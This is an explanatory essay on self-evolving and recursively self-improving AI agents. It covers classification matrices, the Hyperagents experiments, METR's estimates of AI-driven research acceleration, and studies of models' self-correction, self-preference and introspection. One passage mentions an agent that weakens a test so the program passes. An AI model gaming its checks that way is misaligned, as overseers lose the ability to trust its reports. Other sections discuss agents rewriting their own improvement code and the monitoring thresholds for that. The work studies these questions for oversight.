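| Updates | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The goals come from a fixed pool of tasks, the feedback from the simulator's built-in check of whether the robot succeeded, and the updates from a training algorithm that engineers chose in advance. The other example is VisPlay, which trains a model to answer questions about images.

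| VisPlay | H | B | E | A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goals | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Feedback | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Updates | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The goal row has two 1s because the unlabelled images were there from the start and a part of the model called the Questioner makes up questions about them. The feedback comes from a vote among several answers the model gives to the same question. The updates again come from a training algorithm that the agent didn't write.

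A loop passes the autonomy test on its three parts if column H contains only zeros, and the self-reference test if column A contains at least one 1. Both systems pass the autonomy test, but only VisPlay passes the self-reference test. That doesn't make VisPlay's feedback better. If most of VisPlay's answers to a question are wrong in the same way, the vote rewards the mistake, whereas a simulator can detect that a robot has dropped the cup.

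Jiang's survey covers only agents that take in or produce something other than text, such as screen pixels or motor commands. The repair agent works only in text, so it falls outside the survey, but the matrix doesn't depend on this restriction. Suppose that employees wrote all the tests before the agent's first night, and that each night's run counts as one cycle.

| Repair agent | H | B | E | A |
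|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goals | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Feedback | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Updates | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The company's instruction sets the general goal, the state of the program determines which tests are failing, and the agent uses its notes to choose among the failures. The tests supply the feedback. Engineers wrote the rule that adds a note to the memory file after every run, and the model writes the note. A stricter reader might say that the whole night's work has a single goal, the company's, and delete the ones under E and A in the first row. The repair agent would still count as self-evolving because of the last row, if its notes change what some later run does.

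Suppose an employee adds a test for a new feature on Wednesday. A person has now supplied feedback while the loop was running, so the feedback row gets a 1 under H and the agent fails the autonomy test, even though its model and harness have not changed since Tuesday. The company could make the agent pass the autonomy test again by forbidding employees to write tests, but that would make the agent worse at its job.

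Similarly, an agent that weakens a test so that the program passes has helped supply its own feedback, which arguably puts a 1 under A in the feedback row. The agent then supplies more of the loop even though the program is worse.

The word "self-evolving" adds nothing to the matrix and leaves out most of its information about the loop. If column H is empty, each row must have a 1 in at least one of the other three columns, which allows seven combinations. Three rows therefore give 7 × 7 × 7 = 343 matrices. Only 27 of them have no 1 under A, so the other 316 all count as self-evolving.

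### How sixteen approaches come out

Jiang applies the tests to sixteen established approaches in machine learning.

| Verdict | Approaches |
|---|---|
| Not an autonomous learning loop of the kind surveyed | Self-training, test-time adaptation, test-time scaling, self-correction, interactive imitation learning |
| Never passes the self-reference test | Continual learning, reinforcement learning from human feedback |
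| Depends on the particular method | Self-improvement, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, agentic reinforcement learning, prompt and workflow optimisation, experiential learning |
| Always self-evolving | Self-play, automatic curriculum learning, self-rewarding and label-free reinforcement learning, recursive self-improvement |

The prefix "self-" is a poor guide to whether an approach is self-evolving. Of the six approaches with the prefix in their names, three are always self-evolving, two are not, and self-improvement depends on the method. Automatic curriculum learning, which adapts the choice of tasks to the agent's measured competence, is self-evolving even though its name lacks the prefix.

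Jiang's definition excludes interactive imitation learning as not autonomous, because a human expert supplies actions during learning. It excludes self-training because that method applies to classifiers, which only sort inputs into categories, while the definition is about agents built on large general-purpose models.

Some approaches can be either fixed or self-evolving depending on the method, and the difference is often which model writes the update. When GPT-4o guides the weaker GPT-3.5-Turbo in the TextGrad method, a separate model writes the changes, so the loop is fixed. In ExpeL, the model that does the tasks also writes the lessons for later tasks, so the loop is self-evolving.

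Self-correction doesn't count as self-improvement because it changes nothing about the agent that outlasts the task. The repair agent does both. When a patch fails its test and the model writes a better one, that is self-correction. The corrected patch lasts, but it belongs to the program, so if the run ended there, the next night's agent would be the same as before. The note at the end of the run changes the agent. Another survey, *What Improves, Who Drives It* (Liu, Feng and colleagues, 2026), likewise counts keeping a revised piece of work as a lasting improvement of the agent only if the revision also changes something reusable, such as the agent's parameters or harness.

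### Other definitions, other verdicts

Jiang's autonomy test classifies human contributions by when people made them. Task lists, answer keys, checking programs and outside judges all go under B if people fixed them before the first cycle. The test needs some rule like this, because no system would pass if all human work counted against it. But under this rule, a system can rely on a thousand tests that people wrote on the first day and still count as autonomous, while a single human approval on the second day disqualifies it. The test is therefore a sensible way to find out whether a loop can run unattended, but a bad way to find out how much of the improvement people are responsible for.

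A second choice is whether to count a copy of the agent as part of the agent. Suppose the company has another model score the repair agent's patches. If that model is a copy of the agent's own model, saved before the first night, Jiang counts its scores as coming from the agent. If it comes from a different developer, its scores go under B. Jiang's reason is that models reportedly prefer their own text, and this bias could plausibly pass to later versions. Jiang also acknowledges that a frozen copy differs from a judge that keeps changing with the agent, since only the changing judge connects one cycle to the next. Two loops with the same structure can therefore be classified differently because of the judge's origin. Experiments on how models treat their own errors can help show whether that origin matters.

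Other researchers define self-improvement differently. Niu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence*, count a system as improving itself during deployment if it uses feedback to do better, either by changing its state or just by doing more computation. A model that answers a question ten times and keeps the most common answer qualifies, even though this doesn't improve its later answers. Gao, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Self-Evolving Agents*, require a lasting change but accept feedback that comes entirely from the environment. They set no strict cut-off, and describe a range from "proto-evolution" to "strong self-evolution".

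| Question | Jiang's answer | Another answer | What would change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does human work done beforehand rule out autonomy? | No | Yes | No system would qualify |
| Does a frozen copy of the agent's model count as the agent? | Yes | No | A loop whose only 1 under A comes from such a copy would become a fixed loop |
| Must the change outlast the task? | Yes | No (Niu and colleagues) | Self-correction would qualify |
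| Must the agent supply part of the loop? | Yes | No (Gao and colleagues) | SimpleVLA-RL would probably qualify |

A customer who wants to know whether the repair agent will do better next month needs Jiang's answer to the third question. One who only wants tonight's patch to be right can use Niu and colleagues' definition. The definitions don't conflict if speakers say which one they are using, and the matrix helps them do so.

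It is less clear that the self-evolving loops have much in common beyond the definition. Jiang acknowledges that researchers haven't made the comparisons that would show whether an agent's gains come from supplying part of its own loop or from something else, such as extra computation, so the term "self-evolving" may group together systems that behave differently.

There is better evidence about the feedback row of the matrix. In *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) surveyed 1,250 papers and ranked sources of feedback by strength, from formal proof checkers at the top to a model's unaided opinion of its own work at the bottom. They found that methods with stronger feedback had demonstrated stronger improvement. They also report that almost every new system for revising output relies on an outside signal, such as the result of running the code, and call this "a retreat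 from autonomy that improved reliability". A 1 under A in the feedback row is therefore a reason to be cautious about the results, even though "self-evolving" sounds like praise.

### Improving the thing that makes the improvements

The repair agent's notes may make it better at repairs every month, but its harness will still prompt for notes in the same way in a year's time. Tennison Liu and Mihaela van der Schaar argued in a 2025 position paper that a truly self-improving agent must be able to adapt its own learning process. They call this ability intrinsic metacognitive learning. It has three components: assessing one's own abilities and ways of learning, planning what to learn and how, and looking back on past learning in order to learn better. Most existing agents, they said, depend instead on fixed loops that people designed. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

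1. A fixed learning procedure suits some tasks and some levels of ability better than others.
2. An agent that keeps improving will meet new tasks and reach new levels of ability.
3. So its procedure will stop suiting it, and something will have to change the procedure.
4. If people make that change, the agent's further improvement depends on them.
5. So an agent that keeps improving without people must change its own procedure.

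Steps 1 to 3 make an empirical claim, which could be false of a procedure general enough to suit everything the agent meets. Step 5 explains the word "truly" and adds a claim of independence, that people (*b*) don't redesign how the agent learns (*c*). An agent that fails this test may still be self-improving in the reflexive sense, as the repair agent is.

The best test of the first three steps comes from Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Hyperagents*. They started from the Darwin Gödel Machine, an earlier system by two of them that rewrites its own code. It works in rounds:

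1. A selection rule picks an agent from an archive, favouring those that score well and have produced few successors.
2. A fixed prompt gives a language model the agent's code, a log of one of its attempts at a programming task and the test results, and asks for one plan that would make it better at coding.
3. The agent edits its own code to carry out the plan.
4. The new agent takes the tests and, if it runs, joins the archive.

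The agent can't change the prompt in step 2, but it can still get better at improving itself because both the tests and step 3 involve programming. This depends on the task requiring the same skill as self-modification. As Zhang and colleagues point out, getting better at writing poetry wouldn't make an agent better at editing its own code.

A hyperagent has no such fixed step. It is one program with two parts, a task agent that does the work and a meta agent that modifies the program. The meta agent's first instruction is to modify any part of the code. The meta agent is part of that code, so it can rewrite how it makes later changes.

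The two systems did about equally well on a set of programming tasks. Hyperagents went from solving 8% of the full set to 27%, and the Darwin Gödel Machine had gone from 14% to 31%. Zhang and colleagues then tried two other tasks: predicting whether a conference had accepted a research paper, and writing the reward function, the formula that scores a robot's behaviour in training, for a simulated four-legged robot. The table gives the median test score over five runs.

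| System | Improvement step | Paper decisions | Robot rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | None | 0.0 | 0.060 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | Fixed, designed for coding | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine, customised | Fixed, redesigned by people for these tasks | 0.590 | 0.348 |
| Hyperagents with the meta agent locked | Fixed, very simple | 0.0 | 0.213 |
| Hyperagents | Editable by the agent | 0.710 | 0.372 |

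The second row supports Liu and van der Schaar's first three steps, since a procedure designed for one kind of task failed on others. The third row shows how the procedure did after engineers customised it. Hyperagents scored higher than this customised version on both tasks, but neither difference was statistically significant. The editable step therefore replaced the engineers' customisation and worked about as well. This makes the system less dependent on engineers, but it probably can't yet do anything they couldn't.

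The starting score of 0.0 on paper decisions exaggerates the agent's gains. The starting agent's answers scored zero because they were in the wrong format, so part of the improvement to 0.710 came from learning the right format. If the conference had accepted half the papers, random guesses in the right format would have scored about 0.5.

Better scores don't prove that an agent has become better at improving. Liu and colleagues make this point about the whole field, and reserve "recursive self-improvement" for cases in which the mechanism that produces the improvements also gets better. Zhang and colleagues tested for this directly. They took meta agents from the finished runs, prevented them from changing further, and gave each one fifty rounds to produce a good agent for an unfamiliar task, which was grading solutions to Olympiad mathematics problems. They then measured how far the best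 new agent outscored the one the meta agent had started from.

| What they carried over from earlier runs | Median gain after 50 rounds |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.0 |
| The task agent only | 0.100 |
| The meta agent only | 0.620 |
| Both | 0.630 |

Almost all the benefit came from the meta agent, which had never seen the grading task. Agents from the customised Darwin Gödel Machine gained nothing in a similar test. These results are good evidence that "improves its ability to improve" can describe something measurable. But here too the starting agent scored zero because of its format. When Zhang and colleagues unlocked the meta agents and allowed 200 rounds, hyperagents with earlier experience reached 0.640 and fresh ones reached 0.610, not a significant difference. The experience seems to have saved time more than it raised the final score.

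The improved meta agents had written themselves a memory file and a tool for tracking scores. In one entry, they noted that the 55th generation was the most accurate at judging papers but rejected too many, and that the 64th was better balanced. This record-keeping is much like step 7 of the repair agent, except that no engineer designed it.

Both systems get the same entries in Jiang's matrix, with a 1 under A in the update row and nowhere else, because people fixed the tasks and scoring beforehand and the agent writes changes to its own code. Jiang treats an agent's rewriting its own improvement mechanism as a special case of that entry. To show the difference, the matrix would need another row for who supplies the procedure that writes the updates, and then perhaps a row for who supplies the procedure that changes that one.

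Zhang and colleagues let their meta agent edit itself to avoid this regress, in which adding a higher-level system to improve the meta agent only moves the fixed part up a level. In their main experiments, they still kept the tasks, scoring, selection rule, number of rounds and underlying language model fixed. They write that "every implemented system has some fixed boundary," which agrees with Ashby's point that some larger rule always stays the same. So Liu and van der Schaar's requirement is reasonable if it means that the agent can change more of its learning process than current agents can, but no program could meet it if it means the whole process.

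### What "recursive self-improvement" refers to

The mathematician I. J. Good proposed in 1965 that a machine better than people at every intellectual activity could design still better machines, which would lead to an "intelligence explosion". The writer Eliezer Yudkowsky later popularised the term "recursive self-improvement" for this kind of process. The term is now common in research, journalism and policy, where it has several meanings.

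| Source | What recursive self-improvement requires | Whether it exists |
|---|---|---|
| Jiang | A system rewrites its own improvement procedure | Yes, for example Promptbreeder, from 2023 |
| Liu and colleagues | The mechanism that produces improvements itself gets better | Yes, in experiments such as those on hyperagents |
| Chen and colleagues, for the "open-ended" kind | The system also changes how it improves, with no fixed outside standard | Hyperagents don't meet this, because their scoring is fixed |
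| AI Security Institute | AI research needs no human intervention | No |

The last definition comes from the *Technical primer* published on 30 November 2026 by the AI Security Institute, a British government body. According to the primer, AI agents at the leading companies write code and run experiments, and in some projects they propose and test their own ideas, but people still set the priorities and judge which results to pursue. Someone who uses Jiang's definition can therefore say that recursive self-improvement is years old, and someone who uses the institute's can say that it hasn't happened, without disagreeing about what any system does.

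None of these definitions implies explosive growth. Suppose the first round of improvement adds 10 points to some score, and every later round adds g times as much as the round before. If g is 0.5, the gains are 10, 5, 2.5 and so on, and the total never reaches 20. If g is 1.2, the gains are 10, 12, 14.4 and so on, and the total grows without limit. Both processes are recursive, so we can't tell from that word which one we have. Zhang and colleagues say their results do not yet establish self-accelerating improvement.

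The definitions also differ on what is being improved. *What do people mean by "recursive self-improvement"?*, a post on an internet forum, contrasts an "easy" and a "hard" version. In the easy version, AIs replace human researchers and develop "other, better AI". In the hard version, an AI makes a more efficient version of itself that keeps its memories and goals. Only the hard version is strictly self-improvement, because in the easy version the AI builds a different AI. Lermen, in *The Term Recursive Self-Improvement Is Often Used Incorrectly*, reserves the term for a system that modifies itself directly and understands what it is modifying, such as a model that realised its working memory was too small and enlarged it.

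In *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Salvaggio (2026) asks what the "self" in self-improvement is supposed to be. For example, Anthropic's Claude writes much of the code for developing later models, and there are at least three candidates for the "self" in that process.

When Claude writes code for training its successor, its own parameters stay the same, and the improved model has a new set of parameters. So "Claude is improving itself" is true only if "Claude" means the whole series of models rather than a single model.

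If "self" refers to the company, the statement is true but unremarkable. A factory can use its lathes to make better lathes, but people don't call the lathes self-improving.

The third candidate, the whole research process, does improve itself. It consists of models, computers, data and the people who direct the work. We can find the smallest system that improves itself by removing the parts that the improvement doesn't need, as we did with the driver of a self-driving car. On current evidence, it still needs the people. Salvaggio describes an experiment from the summer of 2026 in which agents tackled research questions from unpublished conference papers, and the researchers who had written the papers graded the results. The agents managed the engineering, but did badly at choosing hypotheses, deciding what evidence would settle a question and recognising when an approach had failed. Models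 have improved since, so this result may not last, but it fits the AI Security Institute's later account of what people still do.

Salvaggio also doubts that a closed loop would keep improving, and compares it to a microphone that picks up its own loudspeaker. Many copies of one model tend to repeat each other's choices, so something has to bring in variety. Hyperagents are some evidence on both sides, because the versions that kept an archive of varied agents improved, while versions in which each new agent replaced the last made little progress.

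### AI's share of AI research

Chen and colleagues cite Anthropic's statement that, as of May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that the company merged into its software. This figure doesn't measure how much faster the research goes. If writing code used to take half of a research team's time and Claude did all of it instantly, the team would only go twice as fast.

The other figure, from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), is AI's share of an acceleration in model improvement. METR, which evaluates AI systems, spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's data and interviewed about fifteen employees. According to Lorica's summary in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR estimates that Anthropic is improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributes about 80% of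 the current acceleration to AI. If the old pace was 1 and the new one is 2, AI accounts for 0.8 of the extra 1, and the pace without its help would be about 1.2. It doesn't follow that AI does 80% of the research, or that the work would continue without the people.

The estimate is uncertain. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) puts the central figure at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analysing the benchmarks give figures between 1.1 and 2.9, and including other companies' models lowers the figure to 1.4. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative because it said the evidence could help competitors. Salvaggio adds that the benchmarks consist of tasks whose answers a program can check, which are the tasks that current training methods improve most.

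Estimates like this one may get harder to make. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) conclude from METR's evaluations of public models that the abilities relevant to AI research are growing quickly and becoming harder to measure.

If we fill in Jiang's matrix for a whole AI company, nearly every row has a 1 under both H and A. People set priorities, judge results and approve code changes. Agents write most of those changes and sometimes propose ideas, and automatic tests and other models also judge results. Because of the 1s under H, this isn't an autonomous learning loop by Jiang's criteria. But the matrix would look the same whether people made 90% of the decisions or 1%, so it can't show whether their share is shrinking, which is the trend that worries people. For that we need to measure proportions, as Anthropic did when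 it found that Claude Code users made most of the planning decisions but few of the execution decisions.

Anyone who wants to regulate the process has to decide at what point regulation should begin. The Institute for Security and Technology, an American research organisation, says there are no agreed signals for when self-improvement should lead to closer monitoring, and has started a project to develop some. Jackson, who leads the project, asks in *Drawing the Line on Recursive Self-Improvement* how to distinguish self-improvement from routine AI development and which set-ups need stronger safeguards. The institute's *Recursive Self Improvement Initiative* aims to monitor "systems that can modify their own behavior". Taken literally, that phrase covers the repair agent, whose notes change what it does the following night, so the phrase alone can't determine where regulation should begin.

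People can disagree about whether a model has crossed even a written threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that its July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research.

A threshold based on particular contributions might be easier to apply. For example, a company could be required to report once no person chooses the research goals or judges the results for a new model. Inspectors would then have to decide how much judging is enough, since a researcher who approves results without reading them also counts as a 1 under H.

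## Experiments on whether it matters that the object is the agent itself

AI companies now have models do much of the work and much of the judging, and sometimes a model judges its own output. Jiang counts scores from a copy of the agent's model as the agent's own feedback, because models reportedly rate their own text more favorably than other text. If they don't, an engineer learns no more about the checking from "the repair agent checks its own patches" than from "the repair agent checks patches".

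An experimenter can test whether it matters that the object is the agent itself by holding an error, a text or a fact fixed and changing only whether it is the model's own. If the model's behaviour changes, a reader can predict something from "self-correcting" that they couldn't from "corrects errors". If it stays the same, the prefix "self-" adds nothing for anyone who knows how the model treats errors in general.

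A patch can be the repair agent's own because the agent's model wrote it or because the prompt labels it as the agent's work. Perry's torn sack was in fact his, but nothing in the supermarket labeled it as his. An experiment could separate origin from label by having the agent's model rate patches from 0 to 10. That model would have written half of the patches and another model the rest, and the experimenter would put a false label on half of each group. The scores in this table are invented.

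| Invented average scores | Label: "yours" | Label: "another model's" |
|---|---|---|
| The judge wrote the patch | 8 | 6 |
| Another model wrote the patch | 7 | 5 |

Here the label changes the score by 2 points whoever wrote the patch, and the origin changes it by 1 point whatever the label. If the top-left score were 8 and the other three were all 5, neither would matter alone. A patch would score higher only if the judge had written it and it was labeled as the judge's own.

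The effect of a label is easy to test, because the experimenter can put either label on the same patch. It is harder to test whether it matters which model wrote the patch, because another model's patch is a different patch and may be worse. One remedy is to have both models rate both sets of patches. Suppose model A gives its own patches 8 and model B's patches 6, while B gives A's patches 7 and its own 5. B also rates A's patches two points higher, so A's higher scores for its own patches aren't evidence of bias. The models' scores for their own work average 6.5, as do their scores for each other's, so there is no self-preference.

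### Correcting its own errors

In 2023, Huang and colleagues reported that language models could not reliably correct their own reasoning without outside feedback, and sometimes made it worse. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of agents that work on long tasks, describes later studies that found some ability to self-correct under narrower conditions. In one comparison of three models, GPT-3.5 solved 66% of the problems and fixed 26.8% of its own errors, while the strongest model solved 94% but fixed only 16.7%. The strongest model's errors may have been harder to fix. Results like these can't show whether it matters that the errors are the model's own, because they include no comparison with errors from another source.

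Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, made that comparison with 14 open models that don't write out long reasoning before they answer. Each model received a question and a wrong answer, such as "The answer is 3" for 1 + 1. In one condition, the wrong answer was in the user's message. In the other, it was at the start of the model's reply, which the model then continued. Tsui defined the "blind spot" as

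B = 1 − p_own / p_user,

where p_own is how often the model still reaches the right answer after an error in its own reply, and p_user is how often it does so after the same error in the user's message. If a model recovers from 20% of the first kind and 80% of the second, B is 0.75. The average was 64.5%, so the models recovered only about a third as often when the error was in their own reply. They didn't lack the knowledge, because they corrected the same errors elsewhere.

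But Tsui had inserted these errors rather than taking them from the models' own output, so the experiment varied only the label, which was the error's position in the conversation. Tsui also collected errors that models had made and left uncorrected, and moved them into the user's message. The models then caught between 4.3% and 10.8% of them. This is a lower bound, since they might have caught more if the errors had been presented differently, but it is much lower than 64.5%.

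Tsui traces the blind spot to training data. Words such as "Wait" and "However" often introduce a correction. The typical example contains none of these words in several ordinary instruction-following datasets, but 30 in one dataset of reasoning models' output and 170 in another. After training on 5,306 examples from one of the two reasoning datasets, a small Llama model's blind spot shrank by 76.0%. Adding "Wait" after the error shrank the average blind spot by 89.3% without any training. Models that reason at length before answering had little or no blind spot. Qwen3-32B, which can run with or without this reasoning stage, reached the right answer 4.5% of the time without it, 79.3% when "Wait" was added, and 89.4% with the reasoning stage.

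Tsui also examined the activations of two small models, which are the numbers a model computes as it processes text. Tsui averaged the difference between a model's activations for an error in its own reply and for the same error in a user's message. Subtracting this average difference from its activations while the model processed an error in its own reply generally made it correct more errors. Adding "Wait" barely changed the activations in that direction, so at least two mechanisms seem to affect self-correction.

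Chen, Su and colleagues (2026), in *The Self-Correction Illusion*, ran a similar test on agents. They took a wrong claim from the agent's own reasoning, repeated it character for character in a user message, a tool result or a memory block, and then asked the agent to check its reasoning. In ten of twelve combinations of model and task, the agent named and rejected the claim 23 to 93 percentage points more often with the most effective of these three placements. Each combination had only 30 problems.

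For one model doing arithmetic, the rate rose from 16.7% to 70% when the claim appeared in a memory block. Putting the claim inside a tag that named no source raised it to 40%, so a good part of the gain came from separating the claim from the surrounding text. Repeating the claim inside the agent's own reasoning hardly helped. Final answers didn't improve much, because the agents had often worked out the right answer without mentioning the mistake. The label therefore affected whether they reported an error more than whether they solved the problem.

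The repair agent reads its earlier notes from a memory file. If these results apply, it may challenge a mistaken note from last night more readily than a mistaken thought from a minute ago, although it wrote both. But this depends on the prompt. When Chen and colleagues told an agent to treat its memory as true, it adopted a false claim from memory 70% of the time, up from 3.3%.

In both studies, correcting the inserted errors was not "self-correction" on the reflexive reading, because the model had not produced them. The studies come closer to testing the first-person reading, because they measure whether a model treats something differently when the prompt presents it as the model's own. But a model can respond to a marker that begins its own turn without representing anything as itself, just as a sorting machine can respond to a postcode.

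In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) varied origin and label separately in ten models. In one test, models wrote patches for real software bugs and rated how likely the patches were to be correct. The software's own tests showed which patches worked. The table shows the chance that a randomly chosen working patch got a higher rating than a randomly chosen broken one, so higher values mean better judgment.

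| Who wrote the patch | Where the judge saw it | Chance of ranking the pair correctly |
|---|---|---|
| The judge | In a new conversation, in the user's message | 0.99 |
| The judge | In its own previous turn | 0.92 |
| Another model | In the judge's own previous turn | 0.99 |

The models judged patches worse only when they had written the patch themselves and it appeared in their own turn, which resembles the second pattern of invented scores. They were mainly too generous to their own broken patches. This is better evidence than Tsui's or Chen's that it matters whether the work is the model's own, because position alone had no such effect. In some of Khullar and colleagues' other tests, however, models were also lenient towards actions they had not produced. On a related task, allowing one model more reasoning didn't consistently reduce the bias.

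Khullar and colleagues suspect that the models somehow recognise their own work. A simpler explanation is that a model continues as if the work were sound when its own turn contains text it was likely to produce, and does so less with another model's text, which it was less likely to produce. Either way, an engineer who tests the repair agent's judgement on other models' patches will overestimate how well it judges its own.

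### Preferring and recognising its own writing

Claims that models favour their own writing go back mainly to a 2024 study by Panickssery and colleagues. According to *Breaking the Mirror* (2025), they found that leading models recognised and preferred their own text, that better recognition went with stronger preference, and that further training increased both. The models saw no labels showing who wrote each text, so any effect had to come from the texts themselves. But a strong model may prefer its own text because that text is better, and a weak model may fail to spot a bad answer because it can't answer the question itself.

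To deal with the second possibility, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, took cases in which the judge's own answer was wrong or inferior and measured how likely the judge was to vote for it over a better one. They then replaced the judge's answer with another model's equally poor answer to the same question. A judge that favors its own work should vote for its own answer more often than for the substitute. Across 37,448 evaluations, only 10.4% of the apparent self-preference remained after this comparison.

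The remainder varied by model and task. On a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, Qwen2.5-72B had a 62.0% chance of voting for its own wrong answers, 19.3 points more than for other models' wrong answers. For Llama-3.1-8B, the figures were 35.5% and 0.3 points. On news summaries like those in Panickssery and colleagues' study, GPT-4 favoured its own inferior summaries less than other models' inferior summaries, by about 18 points in one dataset and 23 in another.

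Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, removed writing style from the comparison by having ten recent models each choose sets of 20 story ingredients from a common list of 200. The models then rated their own and one another's sets from 1 to 7. A simple classifier could still identify which model had chosen a set 50.7% of the time, compared with 10% by guessing. Without labels, Kimi K2.6 rated its own sets 1.09 points higher than other models' sets, but nearly every other judge also rated Kimi's sets among the best. After excluding two judges that gave almost everything the same few scores, and adjusting for the quality of the sets and the strictness of the judges, Chae and colleagues found an average self-preference of 0.003 points.

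They then ran the two-by-two design with true and false labels.

| Average score from 1 to 7 | Label: "your own selection" | Label: "another language model" |
|---|---|---|
| The judge chose the set | 4.92 | 4.50 |
| Another model chose the set | 4.91 | 4.48 |

The label changed scores by about 0.43 points, and the origin changed them by almost nothing. The small effect of origin resulted partly from the design, because Chae and colleagues had paired sets that the judge rated about equally without labels. The unlabelled experiment is therefore better evidence about origin. All ten judges gave higher scores under the "own" label than under the other one. Compared with their unlabelled scores, six of the ten gave higher scores under the "own" label and lower scores under the other. When the same models judged research proposals, however, the "own" label raised scores for novelty but lowered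 them for feasibility.

Khullar and colleagues found that telling a model it had written an insecure patch made little difference. Average risk ratings under different statements of authorship typically stayed within half a point of each other on a ten-point scale. The shift of 0.43 points on a seven-point scale is also small, so the two results don't clearly contradict each other. It is much smaller than the shifts Khullar and colleagues saw when a model had just produced the work. Taste in stories may also be easier to sway than a judgement about security.

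Chae's judges may have had too little information to recognise their choices. St. Amand, Canavan and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Generated Text Recognition*, tested recognition directly, with up to 21 models on summaries, conversations, safety questions and code. They showed a model two answers and asked which was its own, or showed it one answer and asked whether it had written it. Models tended to label the text they judged better as their own. They often did well when the other text came from a weaker model and worse than chance when it came from a stronger one.

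This can't be the whole explanation, because recognition persisted when the models were equally good. St. Amand and colleagues used ratings based on people's votes to estimate how each model would do against an equally rated one. When two answers appeared together in a user's message, 21 of 23 model configurations scored above chance, and 17 of those were clearly above it. Results varied a great deal with the task and the form of the question.

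They also trained one model, GPT-OSS 20B, to identify another model's answers as its own. When it later judged answers for quality, it ranked the other model's answers an average of 1.14 places higher than before. The reverse experiment gave a smaller shift of 0.33 places. These shifts suggest that a model can come to prefer whatever it identifies as its own, even when the identification is false. But training a model to pick certain texts when asked "Which did you write?" may simply make it pick them when asked "Which is better?"

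Another explanation is familiarity. A text can be predictable to a model because the model writes in a similar way, and the model may score predictable text higher. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) compared outputs that were about equally predictable to the judge and measured self-preference as a ratio, where 1 means none. For the most predictable outputs, the ratio was 1.48 on programming tasks and 1.03 on medical ones. Familiarity may therefore explain nearly all the preference on medical tasks but leave a substantial part of it unexplained on programming tasks.

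Unlabelled recognition bears on the reflexive reading, which depends on whether the judge really produced the text. It could also meet part of the first-person reading's requirements. The repair agent needs some way to connect a log line about "agent 7" with itself, and recognising its own style in agent 7's patch might provide one. But Perry acted on his realisation that the torn sack was his, by stopping to straighten it, while a model can sort texts by style without using the result for anything else.

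### Knowing facts about itself

A person usually knows that she is hungry without watching her own behaviour, while other people have to infer it. Philosophers call this privileged access. An experimenter can test a language model for it by comparing the model's answers about itself with a second model's answers about the first, based on the same evidence.

*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment that Binder and colleagues published in 2024. They trained one model to predict its own behaviour in imagined situations, and trained a second on records of the first model's behaviour to make the same predictions. The first model was more accurate, which suggests that it used information that the records didn't contain.

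Song and colleagues found no such advantage when they compared models' judgements about grammar with the probabilities the models gave to sentences. A model's judgements matched its own probabilities no better than they would match those of a sufficiently similar model. This comparison matters because, as Lindsey explains in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), models predict similar models better than dissimilar ones, and each model is most similar to itself. A model might therefore predict itself better than other models can without introspecting, just as an identical twin might predict a woman better than a stranger could without access to her mind.

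In *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025), Song and colleagues tested another apparent success. After writing a sentence, some models could classify their own temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a model picks its words, as high or low. Song and colleagues had other models predict the setting from the same instruction and sentence. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) reports that the model that wrote the sentence did no better than the others. Models told to write a "crazy" sentence generally reported a high temperature whatever the setting. There is also little reason to expect a model to have internal access to its temperature, since other software applies it after the model has calculated its probabilities.

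Lindsey's own 2025 experiment is harder to explain in this way. Lindsey added the activation pattern for a concept, such as writing in capital letters, to a model's activations while it processed an ordinary request, and asked whether it noticed anything unusual. In some trials the model said it did and named the concept. Another model given the same prompt would have had no evidence of the change, because the change didn't affect the prompt's text.

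Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, accept that this test involves privileged access, but doubt that the models were detecting a change to their activations in particular. They added a third kind of trial, in which they left the model's activations alone and told it in the prompt that it was obsessed with a concept. Two open models that had seemed to pass Lindsey's test often reported a change to their activations in these trials too. Even when Singh and colleagues offered "the prompt" as a possible answer, the models couldn't tell the two kinds of interference apart. They may have detected only that something was odd.

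*Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) likewise found that two large open models could often tell that something had happened but not what. Their most common wrong guess was "apple". The evidence from Qwen-32B is better. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) gave it a document arguing that AI introspection is possible, and its detection rate rose from 0.3% to 39.9%, while false alarms rose by only 0.6%. Its reports carried 1.05 bits of information about which of nine concepts the researchers had added. Perfect identification would carry about 3.2 bits if the concepts were equally common, so the reports were informative but far from reliable.

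In other experiments, a much simpler predictor does at least as well as the model. In one, models predicted how strongly they would favor a false statement in the prompt, such as that Rome is the capital of France, over what they had learned in training. On one version of the task, Llama 3-70B chose the correct level out of three 46% of the time. A simple classifier by Singh and colleagues, which saw only the names involved, scored 50%.

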